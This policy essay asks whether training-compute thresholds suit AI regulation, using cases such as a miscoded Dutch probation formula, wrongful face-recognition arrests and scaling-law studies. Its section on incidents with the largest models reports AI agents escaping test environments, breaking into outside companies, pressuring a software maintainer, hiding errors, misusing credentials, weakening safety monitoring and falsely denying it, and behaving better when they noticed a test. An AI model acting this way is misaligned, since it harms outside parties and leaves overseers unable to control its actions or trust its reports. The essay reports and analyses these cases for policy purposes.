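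Angela Lipps spent six months in jail after a false facial recognition match. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match as sufficient grounds for an arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (June 2026) reported more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That count is a minimum because it leaves out anyone who never learned that a face match had led to their arrest.

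### A miscoded probation formula

From 2018 until February 2026, the three Dutch probation organisations used OxRec, a formula developed by researchers at Oxford University, to estimate how likely suspects and convicts were to reoffend. Staff entered 13 characteristics, including age, income and drug misuse. The software added up a weight for each, converted the total into a percentage and rated the risk as low, medium or high. The organisations ran it more than 43,500 times a year and used the results in their advice to prosecutors and judges.

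The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) read the program code and found that the formulas for prisoners and for everyone else had been swapped. According to its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the swap made prisoners' estimated risk of reoffending too low and other people's too high. The code also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. The probation version treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis received scores that were too low. These faults had been there since 2018.

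To estimate the effect, the inspectorate ran about 2.9 million combinations of answers through both the faulty and the correct calculation. For general reoffending, the faulty version assigned the wrong category to 21 percent of them, 14 percent too low and 7 percent too high. For violent reoffending, the figure was about 6 percent. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), described this as errors in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations", which goes beyond the evidence because the simulation gave every combination equal weight, while real defendants cluster in some combinations and rarely appear in others. Multiplying 21 percent by 43,500 would give about 9,100 wrong categories a year, but the true number could be much higher or lower.

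The inspectorate did not study how the scores affected advice or sentences, so the number of people harmed is also unknown. It did find reasons to suspect an effect. Staff reached the same risk category as the tools in about 80 percent of cases, and they were told in an internal podcast that without OxRec their judgment was no better than a coin toss.

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the errors came from the local software, which the developers had no part in. His statement is consistent with the inspectorate's account of the swapped formulas. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model's safety depends on its setting, because nobody could have found the swap by examining Oxford's published formula. But the inspectorate also criticised the formula's origins. Its developers had fitted it to Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and its area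 under the curve fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in a Dutch test.

The organisations stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. The Dutch justice ministry intends to bring it back once it is fixed.

### Distance below the thresholds

None of these systems comes near a compute threshold. Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Training a model of this kind with 100 inputs on 400,000 patient records, in 100 passes through the data at 6 FLOP per weight per record, would take 6 × 100 × 400,000 × 100 = 2.4 × 10^10 FLOP. A laptop performing ten billion operations a second would finish in 2.4 seconds.

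Training a face-recognition network takes far more compute. Vendors rarely publish the details, so this estimate is based on a network of a common research size that uses 24 billion FLOP to process one photograph. Training takes about three times as much per photograph, or 7.2 × 10^10 FLOP. With 10 million photographs and 20 passes through them, the total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

| System | Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) | How far below 10^25 |
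|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS wage-averaging rule | Programmers wrote the rule, so there was no training | 0 | Below any threshold |
| OxRec | 15 original inputs, 37,100 prisoners, 100 passes | 3 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^16 times |
| Logistic regression like Epic's first model | 100 inputs, 400,000 records, 100 passes | 2.4 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^14 times |
| Face-recognition network | 10 million photographs, 20 passes | 1.4 × 10^19 | 700,000 times |

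Even if the assumptions were badly wrong, these systems would still fall far below the compute thresholds. A face-recognition model trained on a billion photographs would be about 7,000 times below the EU threshold. A cost-prediction model with 1,000 inputs and 10 million patient records, which might resemble the one Obermeyer and colleagues audited, would take about 6 × 10^12 FLOP to train.

Lowering the threshold would therefore not answer the critics. A cut-off low enough to include the face-recognition network would cover anyone who ran a single modern AI chip for about ten hours, and it would still miss the other four systems. To include the logistic regression, legislators would have to cover calculations that students do on laptops, almost all of them harmless. No cut-off, however low, would cover the MiDAS rule. A legislature that wants to regulate these systems needs a different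 trigger, as defenders of compute thresholds such as Heim and Koessler already accept.

### What the cases can establish

These cases show that small systems can do serious harm. The causes include a badly chosen target, a wage rule that counted weeks of work that never happened, swapped formulas, and police who may have mistaken a lead for proof. The cases also support the critics' third premise, that training compute does not track faults of this kind, at least among small systems. Only tests can show whether very large models are more dependable in the same jobs.

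These cases can't show how common such failures are. The Epic model came under scrutiny partly because one of its customers was a university hospital with researchers able to test it, and Lipps's case became public because she sued. Sound systems rarely attract a lawsuit or a journal article, and some faulty ones never come to light. Calculating a failure rate would require choosing systems without knowing which had failed. The Dutch inspectorate came a little closer to that in its first investigation of algorithms, when it examined four risk tools that the probation service used and found coding errors in one. But four tools from a single service are too few to support a general rate, and the inspectorate had picked them because they mattered to the service's work.

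A fair comparison would also need to include what people do without the software. In Michigan, the agency reversed 44 percent of the findings that investigators had handled. If human staff also wrongly accuse many claimants, the software is responsible for only part of the damage. For sepsis, the useful comparison is between hospitals with and without the alerts. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues recorded deaths at four health systems that used the alerts, but its design could not show whether they changed the number of deaths.

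The cases also don't show that small systems do more harm than large ones, because they include no large models. People have reported serious harm from chatbots and agents built on large models too. Small statistical systems have been in use longer and in more places, so they would have produced more cases by now even if each one were safer. Supporting premise 2, that documented harm comes mostly from faulty systems in consequential uses, requires a count that includes both small and large systems.

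### Whether existing law already covers them

Some people reply that these systems need no special regulatory trigger because medical-device, discrimination and administrative law already apply to them. The cases partly support this, since existing law covered much of the conduct but mostly took effect after the damage was done.

Medical-device law did little about Epic's first sepsis model. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration first advised in 2022 that software raising alarms for sepsis counts as a medical device, four years after the model came on the market. University researchers exposed the model's weaknesses, and Singh called for more regulatory oversight of such tools in Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021). More than 100 organisations were still using the model in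 2025, which suggests that the 2022 guidance did not force hospitals to replace it.

Enforcing discrimination law depends on someone noticing the discrimination. A patient who is never offered extra care has no reason to suspect an algorithm, and the health-risk algorithm was already in wide use when Obermeyer and colleagues audited it. New York's insurance and health regulators already had the legal power to act, but they learned of the problem from a scientific journal. After the audit was published, they wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the product, and told the company to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

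In Michigan, administrative and constitutional law eventually provided a remedy for some people. Claimants sued in 2015, arguing that the state had taken their property without due process. The case reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice, and in 2022 the court ruled that the claimants could seek compensation. In January 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Michigan Public (2022) notes that not everyone wrongly accused was eligible.

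Courts are still deciding how police may use face recognition matches. In Florence, Kentucky, officers arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's own policy already said that a match alone could not establish identity. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage. The ruling may deter other officers, but it came two years after the arrest, and Osorio has not yet won.

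EU data-protection law required the Dutch probation organisations to assess the privacy risks of all four risk tools, but they had not done so for any. OxRec ran for more than seven years without this assessment. It is still unsettled whether OxRec's use of income and a neighbourhood score amounts to unlawful discrimination. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said that such distinctions can be lawful under strict conditions.

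The EU's new use-based rules may not close the gap quickly. The inspectorate considers OxRec a high-risk system under the AI Act, but the probation organisations have until August 2030 to comply. Some lawyers also question how far the Act reaches. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to explore where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. If a court classified such formulas as traditional statistics, a trigger designed for risky uses of AI would miss one of the clearest recent examples.

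Faults can also go unfixed after they are found. The Dutch benefits agency uses an algorithm to identify and offer help to parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit. In May 2025 the national Court of Audit criticised serious flaws and warned that fraud investigators could see notes from the help programme. In December 2026 the agency was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

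The existing laws did least to make anyone test a system before relying on it, although in some of these cases a basic test would have taken little work. Someone could have found the OxRec swap in an afternoon by running a few invented offenders through the published formula and comparing the results with the software's. Michigan could have had staff check the first hundred fraud findings that MiDAS made on its own. About 85 of them would have been wrong, at the reversal rate the agency later reported.

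## Incident records of the largest models

None of the systems in the case studies was large. When governments wrote the first compute thresholds in 2023 and 2024, nobody could offer comparable cases for large models because the feared harms, such as a model attacking computer networks without human direction, had not happened yet. In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software, carried out such attacks on a small scale.

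### Break-ins by AI agents

The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two advanced models in July with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models went beyond the weaknesses the test was meant to cover, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that the agents had communicated and cooperated beforehand, and that Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside companies from supposedly secure test environments. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attacks in November.

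That July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. In replays of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when researchers told it that the target was a real, uninvolved person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so their better record may not carry over to real work.

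An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI has since started to publish cases in which its agents misbehaved. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the first six under its new disclosure framework appeared in September. They involved unreleased models during training and evaluation, some of which hid errors, misused credentials or moved files online, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. Fried and Sabin (2026) note in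 *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems.

By mid-October the total had reached 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. The four newest involved financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. A few days after that, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

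These figures can't be used to calculate an incident rate. OpenAI chose what to publish, and a company that watches its agents closely will find more misbehaviour than one that hardly looks. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents in a year. If the first detects 40 and publishes half of them, while the second detects 10 and publishes none, the public record will show 20 incidents for the more careful company and none for the other.

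### Whether the risks are still hypothetical

In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that formerly hypothetical risks have become serious, documented concerns. Their examples are models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

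Both descriptions fit the behaviour but not the scale of harm that legislators had in mind. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or losses from the break-ins described above near the scale in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The break-ins also provide no evidence about whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, which was one of the main reasons for having thresholds. A critic can therefore still call the catastrophe hypothetical, although agents have already broken into strangers' computers on their own.

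The smaller incidents' value as evidence about larger ones depends on why they stayed small. If the agents stopped because they had finished a narrow task, the same behaviour in a more capable model with a broader task could do far more damage. If they stopped because ordinary defences held, there is less reason to expect a catastrophe and more reason to favour strengthening defences, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The Australian case is discouraging about those defences, since the government did not know about the breach for months.

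In the July tests by OpenAI and the UK institute, the agents got out because developers and testers had removed the safeguards, so neither test shows how often a released product would do the same. But the people affected had not agreed to take part in a test. Developers also have to switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the most capable models will regularly run without them, often before anyone outside the company knows the models exist. A rule that applied only to products on sale would come too late for these incidents.

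Reliability-focused critics could reasonably cite some of this evidence in support of their own view. The test environments failed to contain the agents, the monitoring missed serious cases for months, and the agents overstepped their instructions, all of which are failures of systems that people trusted. But a malfunctioning sepsis score cannot break into a hospital's database. The damage an unreliable agent can do depends on its abilities, and defenders of compute thresholds rely on that connection. It does not follow that training compute measures those abilities well enough to serve as the trigger.

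### Incidents outside California's threshold

California's threshold of 10^26 operations may have missed the best-known case, the Hugging Face incident. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December that relying on that threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He made the remark while disclosing that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were also below the threshold. He acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so his statement doesn't establish how much compute went into OpenAI's models.

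If McCandlish is right, the miss is harder for defenders to explain than faulty hiring software. They can answer that SB 53 was never meant to cover hiring, but an AI agent attacking a company's computers is close to the centre of what it was meant to cover. The miss supports Hooker's complaint that the relationship between compute and risk changes too quickly for a fixed number, but not the idea that small systems are the main danger, because the models involved were among OpenAI's most advanced. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had given a similar warning about the 10^26 threshold a year earlier. DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

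A lower threshold alone would not have made every such incident reportable. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, either because a frontier model escaped control or because someone gained unauthorised access to its parameters. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone would qualify only if it had also deceived its own developer in this way. The definition covers only frontier models, so a company could be subject to the law because of one enormous model and have no duty to report an attack by a smaller one.

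In November, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency developed in consultation with four outside experts and the state's emergency office. The governor's announcement does not mention the 10^26 threshold, but some of the recommendations would make it less important. One would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Others would widen incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The proposed duty to show that a model can be shut down in an emergency would still apply only to developers of large systems, so the legislature would have to decide again what "large" means.

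Outsiders will not be able to check much of this from companies' incident reports. SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts those reports from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, so researchers will learn something about what went wrong but not which model was responsible.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

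Lawsuits also allege that large models cause harm in ordinary conversation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

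These are allegations, and it will be difficult to decide whether the chatbot caused a particular death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will come to harm whatever the chatbot answers, and it may help others. A list of deaths doesn't show which ones the chatbot caused or how many it prevented, although records of individual conversations may show that it gave plainly dangerous answers.

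If the allegations are true, they don't fit the critics' usual account, because the faulty product is the flagship of one of the biggest developers and runs on some of the largest models. They don't fit the defenders' account either, because the harm reaches one person at a time. Even a thousand deaths in separate conversations would not meet SB 53's test of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The AI Act's duties on large models could apply, because it defines systemic risk more broadly.

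The use-based rules described so far do not solve the problem either. They list activities such as recruitment and lending, but a person may use the same chatbot to do homework and to confide in. A legislature can write a rule for this kind of use once it knows about it, and California already has laws on children's use of AI and on companion chatbots. However, those laws came after chatbots had become popular. A compute threshold could have identified many of the underlying models before release, but this would have helped only if the law had also required developers to test how their models respond to people in distress.

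### What public incident collections count

The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news story or other public account, and editors group accounts of the same event into one incident. They accept alleged harms and near misses as well as proven harms. The database had passed 1,000 incidents by the end of 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents from 2024, 56 percent more than from 2023.

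The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to collect news articles, group them by event and classify the events. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. Its definition of harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property or the environment. A third collection, run by researchers at MIT, uses a language model to sort the incidents in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity, so adding the three totals would count many events more than once.

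All three depend heavily on what journalists and others choose to publish. A strange answer from a famous chatbot attracts more articles than a wrong score in a benefits office, which may stay hidden for years. The totals can rise because AI is doing more harm, because more people are using it, or because more reporters are writing about it. Incident counts also measure harm poorly, since Michigan's roughly 40,000 false fraud accusations would count as one incident, the same as a single wrongful arrest.

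None of the three has a standard field for a model's training compute or parameter count, so no one can tell from their totals whether most AI harm comes from small systems or large ones. Developer and product names are not a reliable guide to size, because one company may sell models of very different sizes under similar names, and many vendors never disclose which model their product uses.

Sorting incidents by model size would also not be enough, because many recent entries concern deepfakes and scams. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator released in 2022, took about 150,000 hours to train on Nvidia A100 chips. At 30 percent of the chips' rated speed, that is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/200 of the EU threshold. When someone uses such a model to make a fake photograph, the harm comes from a fairly small model working as its user intended. Counting that harm as a failure of a small,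 brittle system would inflate the critics' total with cases unrelated to reliability.

### Coding that would test the claim

Researchers could test the claim by taking a random sample of incidents and recording a few more facts about each.

| What to record | Possible values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training; below 10^23; 10^23 to 10^25; 10^25 to 10^26; above 10^26; unknown | Separates systems on either side of the legal thresholds |
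| Basis for the figure | Developer's statement; outside estimate; guess from the type of system | Shows how much the result depends on guesses |
| Cause | Malfunction; deliberate misuse; agent exceeding its instructions; harmful goal set by the designer | Separates unreliable systems from ones that worked as intended |
| People affected and severity | A range for the number, and a grade from inconvenience to death | Stops one arrest from counting the same as 40,000 accusations |
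| Setting | Test; ordinary use | Separates laboratory escapes from failures of products on sale |

Two people should code each incident independently and grade the harm before looking up the model's size, so that their expectations don't influence the grade. For a distilled model, they would need to record its own compute and that of the stronger model it was distilled from. To reduce the bias towards newsworthy cases, they could draw part of the sample from court files, audits and regulators' records. The Dutch probation tool could then appear even if no journalist had written about it.

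Missing compute figures could still prevent a clear answer. Suppose that out of 1,000 incidents, 450 involved models below 10^25 FLOP, 250 involved models above it and 300 involved models of unknown size. The share below the threshold would be 64 percent among the known cases, but it could be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent among all cases, so the coders could not say whether most incidents involved models below the threshold. They could narrow the range by identifying obviously small systems, such as a scoring formula with 13 inputs, without knowing their exact compute.

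Legislators would also want to know how many systems of each size are in use. If 60,000 small systems caused 600 incidents and 30 large models caused 60, small systems would account for ten times as many incidents, but large models would average two incidents each, compared with one for every hundred small systems. The higher total for small systems would favour rules that reach many ordinary systems, while the higher rate for large models would justify giving each of them much closer attention, which a regulator could do for 30 models but not for 60,000.

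## Statistical studies of training compute and general capability

Defenders of compute thresholds say that training compute is an early sign of general capability. Researchers can test this more directly than any claim about harm, because they can estimate many models' training compute and compare it with the models' scores on standard tests. Statistical studies have measured the links in Heim and Koessler's chain from compute to loss and from loss to capability, but not the link from capability to risk.

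### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as its developer uses more compute, data or parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, measures loss on a held-out test set, which is text excluded from the training data. For compute, the formula is usually a power law, so loss shrinks by the same percentage with every tenfold increase. In a 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.05. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or 0.89, and going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP cuts it by about 21 percent. That is a small reduction for a hundredfold increase in compute, but it is regular enough that developers can use cheap training runs to forecast the results of expensive ones.

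The relationship also holds across companies. Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly reach lower loss. Loss only measures how well a model predicts text, but legislators want to know what the model can do. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy also rises predictably with training compute. Such scaling laws fit best when all the models follow one recipe and differ mainly in size, whereas a legal threshold applies to models that different companies built in different years.

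### Test scores across many models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, then used a regression to divide the differences in scores among compute, release period, developer and factors specific to each model.

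Compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models and 45 percent among 122 models from major developers. All measured factors together accounted for 53 percent in the full sample, so nearly half of the variation came from factors specific to individual models, such as their fine-tuning. Compute still had a large effect, with a tenfold increase multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent after correcting for guesses.

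The sample is less varied than its size suggests. Most entries come from a public leaderboard, and 770 of those are versions of only 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside estimates of parameters and training data for large proprietary models, although leaving those models out did not change the main pattern. They excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they lacked data on how much compute those models use to answer.

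Scores on other tests also rise with training compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Above that level, accuracy rose about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the rise was about 17 points, but with much more scatter.

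A single test is useful only for a while, because models eventually answer nearly everything on it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they applied to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a capability number and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope. The three predict the score:

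score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The calculation uses neither compute nor release date, so it does not assume any relationship between compute and capability. When Ho and colleagues plotted the results against compute, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units of capability on average, which is what the best models gained in about eight months.

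Ho and colleagues do not report how closely the index tracks training compute. Their R² of 0.85, the share of variation that a fitted line explains, is for the relationship between the index and the length of tasks that models can complete. Elsewhere, Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. The raw correlation with compute is hard to interpret because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. If a study ignores release date, its estimate of compute's effect includes some of the effect of better methods.

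### Comparing one year's leading models

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier. They calculated this by breaking down the difference in scores between the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best in their last, GPT-4.5, which they estimate took nearly 5,000 times as much compute. With a gap that wide, compute would almost certainly explain most of the improvement. But a regulator may be comparing two rival models from the same year that differ in compute by a factor of two or three.

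Their other results suggest that compute is a poor guide in that situation. Even after they controlled for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, we can estimate how often the model with more compute would score higher when two models come from the same developer and period.

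| Difference in training compute | Chance that the model with more compute scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 58 percent |
| 3 times | 70 percent |
| 10 times | 87 percent |
| 100 times | 99 percent |

A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is above the American state thresholds and one trained with 8 × 10^25 is below them, but the first is only slightly more likely than not to be the better model. The true probability may be higher for flagship models, because the leaderboard includes many minor variants, and lower for models from different companies.

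OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in 2025, about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. GPT-5 also used less training compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had started from a smaller model and put more into its later training. GPT-5 still scored 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, about as much as the best models usually gain in a year.

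The leading models also have similar scores. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had 166 points on the Epoch index, Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the four-point gap between first and third equaled less than four months of progress. Small differences in training or testing methods could change the order.

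Training compute is therefore a good way to separate the most advanced models from much smaller ones, but a poor way to rank the most advanced models. That is mostly enough for a threshold that stays well below the leading models. If the leading models are close to the threshold, the law may cover some and not others because of differences in compute, which is a poor indicator of which model is most capable.

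### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It improves with better model designs, training methods and data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of the progress. Researchers usually express the improvement as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls each year.

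If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, one that took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would take 3.3 × 10^25 in late 2024, 1.1 × 10^25 in late 2025 and about 3.7 × 10^24 in late 2026. A developer could then reach it while staying below both the American and the EU thresholds. This example is hypothetical, since no model had passed 10^26 FLOP by late 2023, but the same problem affects any fixed threshold meant to catch a fixed ability.

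A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is near the bottom of current estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety institute MIRI, examines the models that reached each level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. The paper's forecast for the following year is a factor of 20.

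| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | Needed in late 2026 for what took 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study of pre-training, listed by Epoch AI | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The ranges matter more than the central figures. At the low end of Ho's guess, the ability would still take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, which is above the EU threshold. At the high end, it would take 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

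Several other estimates are close to the lowest one in the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three between about 3 and 4 times a year, including a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. Mertens and colleagues found that improvements shared across the industry amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods they studied, or about 3.5 times a year. They counted improvements private to one company separately, so their measure is narrower than most of the others.

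The estimates differ so much partly because there is little data. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Calculations from a few models can be badly wrong. For example, comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 gives a fivefold reduction in compute in one month, which would compound to a 244-million-fold improvement in a year. Models can also improve more on benchmarks than at practical work, in which case the estimates are too high.

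Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer that today's language models use, and from better balancing model size and training data. The transformer's benefit grew from about 6 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that trend continues at larger scales, developers with small budgets gain less from new methods than the averages imply, which would strengthen the case for compute thresholds. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the American threshold, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolations.

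### How capable models end up below a threshold

Better algorithms, which affect nearly every new model, can put a capable model below a compute threshold, as can distillation, further training, inference compute and specialisation. In each case the threshold fails to identify a powerful model, which is its purpose. Reliability-focused critics object instead that thresholds miss weak models such as Epic's first sepsis formula, which would fall below them even if they measured capability perfectly.

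Distillation can greatly reduce the training compute counted for a model. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation also distorts estimates of training efficiency. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and distilling it, and the lower figure seems to cover only that last step. The larger model has to be trained first and may already have crossed a regulatory threshold, but a different company may distil it and have no duties under the law.

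Further training after the main run used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's largest Llama 3 model on selected examples took only about 1 percent as much compute as its main run. Even a small amount of further training can improve performance substantially. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that used about 2 percent of the original compute.

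Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good answers, has since taken on a much bigger role. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss from the main training run does not reflect it at all. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to an OpenAI proposal to use this loss as a shared limit on development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

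METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but their capability has not risen correspondingly faster. The second link in Heim and Koessler's chain, from loss to capability, is therefore weaker than the smooth curves of the scaling laws suggest. This is not quite the same as a weak link between compute and capability, because reinforcement learning also uses compute, which the state laws count.

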